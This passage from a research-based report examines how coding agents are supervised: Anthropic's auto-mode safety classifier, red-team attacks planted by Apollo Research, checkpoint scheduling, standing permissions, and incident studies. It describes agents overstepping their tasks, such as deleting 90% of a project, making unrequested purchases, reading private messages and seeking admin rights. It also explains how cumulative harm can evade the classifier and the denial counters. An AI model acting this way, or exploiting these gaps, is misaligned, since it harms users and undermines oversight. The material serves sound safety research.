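Specific facts about the environment were more useful. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by telling the classifier more about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work. The miss rate across the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the test used attacks Anthropic had never received, so the improvement wasn't limited to known examples.

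The classifier has more than twenty default rules for blocking actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, rely on untrusted sources, bypass review, or interfere with other people's work. The rules don't include a general limit on accumulated spending or gradual loss of quality. If the user had mentioned the $500 budget, the classifier could in principle add up the earlier purchases, but Anthropic's tests don't measure whether it would.

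Claude Code does keep one running count, of denied actions. After three in a row or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and asks the user to take over, or ends the process if no user is available. This limits an agent that keeps attempting forbidden actions, but it wouldn't stop an agent whose actions are all approved. In the running example, the count would still be zero after the 37 approved actions.

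### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with the classifier in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let it analyze their data. A model rated how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action that caused it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the sessions with the classifier.

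This is better evidence about everyday use than the planted command, but it doesn't show that the classifier caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged more minor problems when the classifier was on, the share of serious ones would fall even if their number stayed the same. The ratings were based on individual harmful actions, so a session in which many small actions added up to serious harm could have been rated harmless.

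Anthropic was evaluating its own product while announcing that the product would become the default. The company still recommends that people personally review important changes to production systems, and in March it wrote that the classifier was arguably a step backward for anyone who carefully reviews every action. The testers' 13.6% shows how inattentive ordinary approval can be, but it doesn't measure how well a careful expert would do.

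Some users choose between the classifier and manual approval depending on the task. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses the classifier for most tasks but checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m. and received three pull requests in the morning. In such runs, only the classifier approves actions along the way, and people review the result.

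### When to ask for confirmation

A person can check an agent's work at a few intermediate points instead of approving every action or reviewing only the result. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculate where to place these checks to save the most time. They first watched eight people supervise agents and found a recurring pattern. People checked whether the latest result was right. If it wasn't, they searched for the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent repeated the work from there.

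Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and will next check at step j. In a simplified form of the model, a confirmation takes time c, inspecting one step during the search takes d, and repeating one step takes r. V(k) is the expected time still needed after step k if later checks are in the best places. The expected time is then

T(i, j) = c + P(no error) × V(j) + Σₘ₌ᵢ₊₁ʲ P(first error at m) × [(m − i)d + (j − m + 1)r + V(m − 1)].

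The algorithm starts from the end of the task, where a check is required, and works backwards to find the j with the lowest expected time for each i. It leaves out the time the user needs to explain a correction, because every error needs a correction wherever the checks are.

The study's shopping task had eight steps, each of which took 20 seconds to repeat. If the agent makes an error at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, the agent must repeat seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. A check after step 4 reduces this to three steps and 60 seconds. If the error comes at the last step, an earlier check only adds time.

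Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. With intermediate checks, the average task took 229 seconds instead of 265, a reduction of 13.5%. The checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred intermediate checks.

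The comparison shows that some intermediate checking can save time. It doesn't show how much the calculated schedule contributed, because no participants used a simpler one, such as a single check halfway through. The researchers tried other schedules only in simulations.

The study also measured time, not safety. Part of the saving came from people considering only the latest steps at each intermediate confirmation, which took 38% less time than a confirmation at the end. Reviewing only recent actions is efficient when every error is in a particular step, but it can hide effects that accumulate across steps. If a user checks the running example's 14 purchases in groups of five, five and four, each group costs at most $200, below the $500 limit.

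The model also assumes that once a user verifies a step, all earlier steps are correct and need no further checking. Zhou and colleagues suggest extending the model to include money and risk, and requiring checks before high-stakes actions.

Better timing doesn't guarantee that people will fix the problems they see. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to supervise agents that use computers, in which the choice of method affected how often users encountered problematic actions more than it affected whether they could correct them.

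### Standing permissions

Users can also avoid prompts by giving permission in advance. Anthropic reported that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing certain shell commands. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice lets it do almost anything. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

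Each permission can be reasonable when the user grants it, but together they may allow much more than the user intended. In the running example, a user who chooses "don't ask again" when approving the first deletion of a backup copy gets no prompt for the last deletion. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that approvals in several production coding agents can remain valid across tasks and sessions, even after the circumstances that justified them have changed.

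Claude Code's auto mode suspends the broadest rules so that they can't bypass the classifier, and restores them when the user switches to another mode.

A product that learns from repeated approvals could make this worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that such approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Refusals can also be ambiguous. One practitioner refused several requests and then watched the agent try another approach. They couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the limit they had tried to set, because each refusal applied to only one action.

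*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether rules that users write in advance could solve both problems. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a scripted day in which an agent took 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond its task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group reviewed every action, and another reviewed only those that a model passed on to them. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

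The group with rules blocked about 40% of the seven unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group asked to approve every action. The adjusted difference was 20 percentage points, with an interval from 8 to 32. Most people in the group with rules had avoided deciding in advance, and 114 of the group's 140 rules were "ask". Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in that group, users approved 133 when prompted, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

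It is unclear why people with rules approved more. They received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, so reducing the number of prompts wasn't enough to make people stricter. Having written rules may have made them feel protected. Yan also assigned some later participants only to the group with rules, so the groups weren't fully random. Some approvals may also have been sensible. In the group that approved everything, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which wasn't part of the task but may have been welcome.

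### Approved actions in incident reports

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analyzed the broadest collection of incidents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which covers 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses.

User approval contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had turned on a mode that approves everything, and in 31, some of which overlap with the 80, a prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. For example, a prompt might show only "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains, so the user could approve a harmful action without knowing it.

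Zhong and colleagues don't count the cases in which a user approved each action separately and only the combination caused harm. Their closest example involves a standing permission. A user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. This made sense for the cleanup, but the protection stayed off, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

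Public reports probably underrepresent harm that accumulates slowly. In the reports that made clear when users noticed the harm, 83% had noticed it immediately. A wiped drive is easy to notice and attribute to an agent, whereas a gradual loss of test coverage may never lead to a report. The three incidents that Anthropic says its classifier prevented inside the company have a similar bias, because a list of blocked actions can't include harm that came entirely from actions the classifier allowed. One was an attempt to publish an internal report on a public website, another was a command to stop processes on about two thousand machines, and the third was a request for full administrative control when the task required only permission to read billing data. The classifier could recognize each from one action and the user's request.

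Zhong and colleagues propose letting the agent work on a staged version of the files, so that its changes don't affect the originals until the user accepts them. Their system, YoloFS, records the effects of each command and lets the agent undo its mistakes. At the end, the user reviews all the remaining changes together. In the running example, this review would show that all three backup copies were about to disappear, while the user could still keep one.

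In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent took the changes to be part of its task, so preventing the damage depended on the user noticing it in the final review. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS had fewer interruptions than an ordinary agent and the same 99% success rate. YoloFS can't make an agent unread a secret, so it asks for permission before allowing access to sensitive files. It also can't hold payments and emails for review, because they leave the file system.
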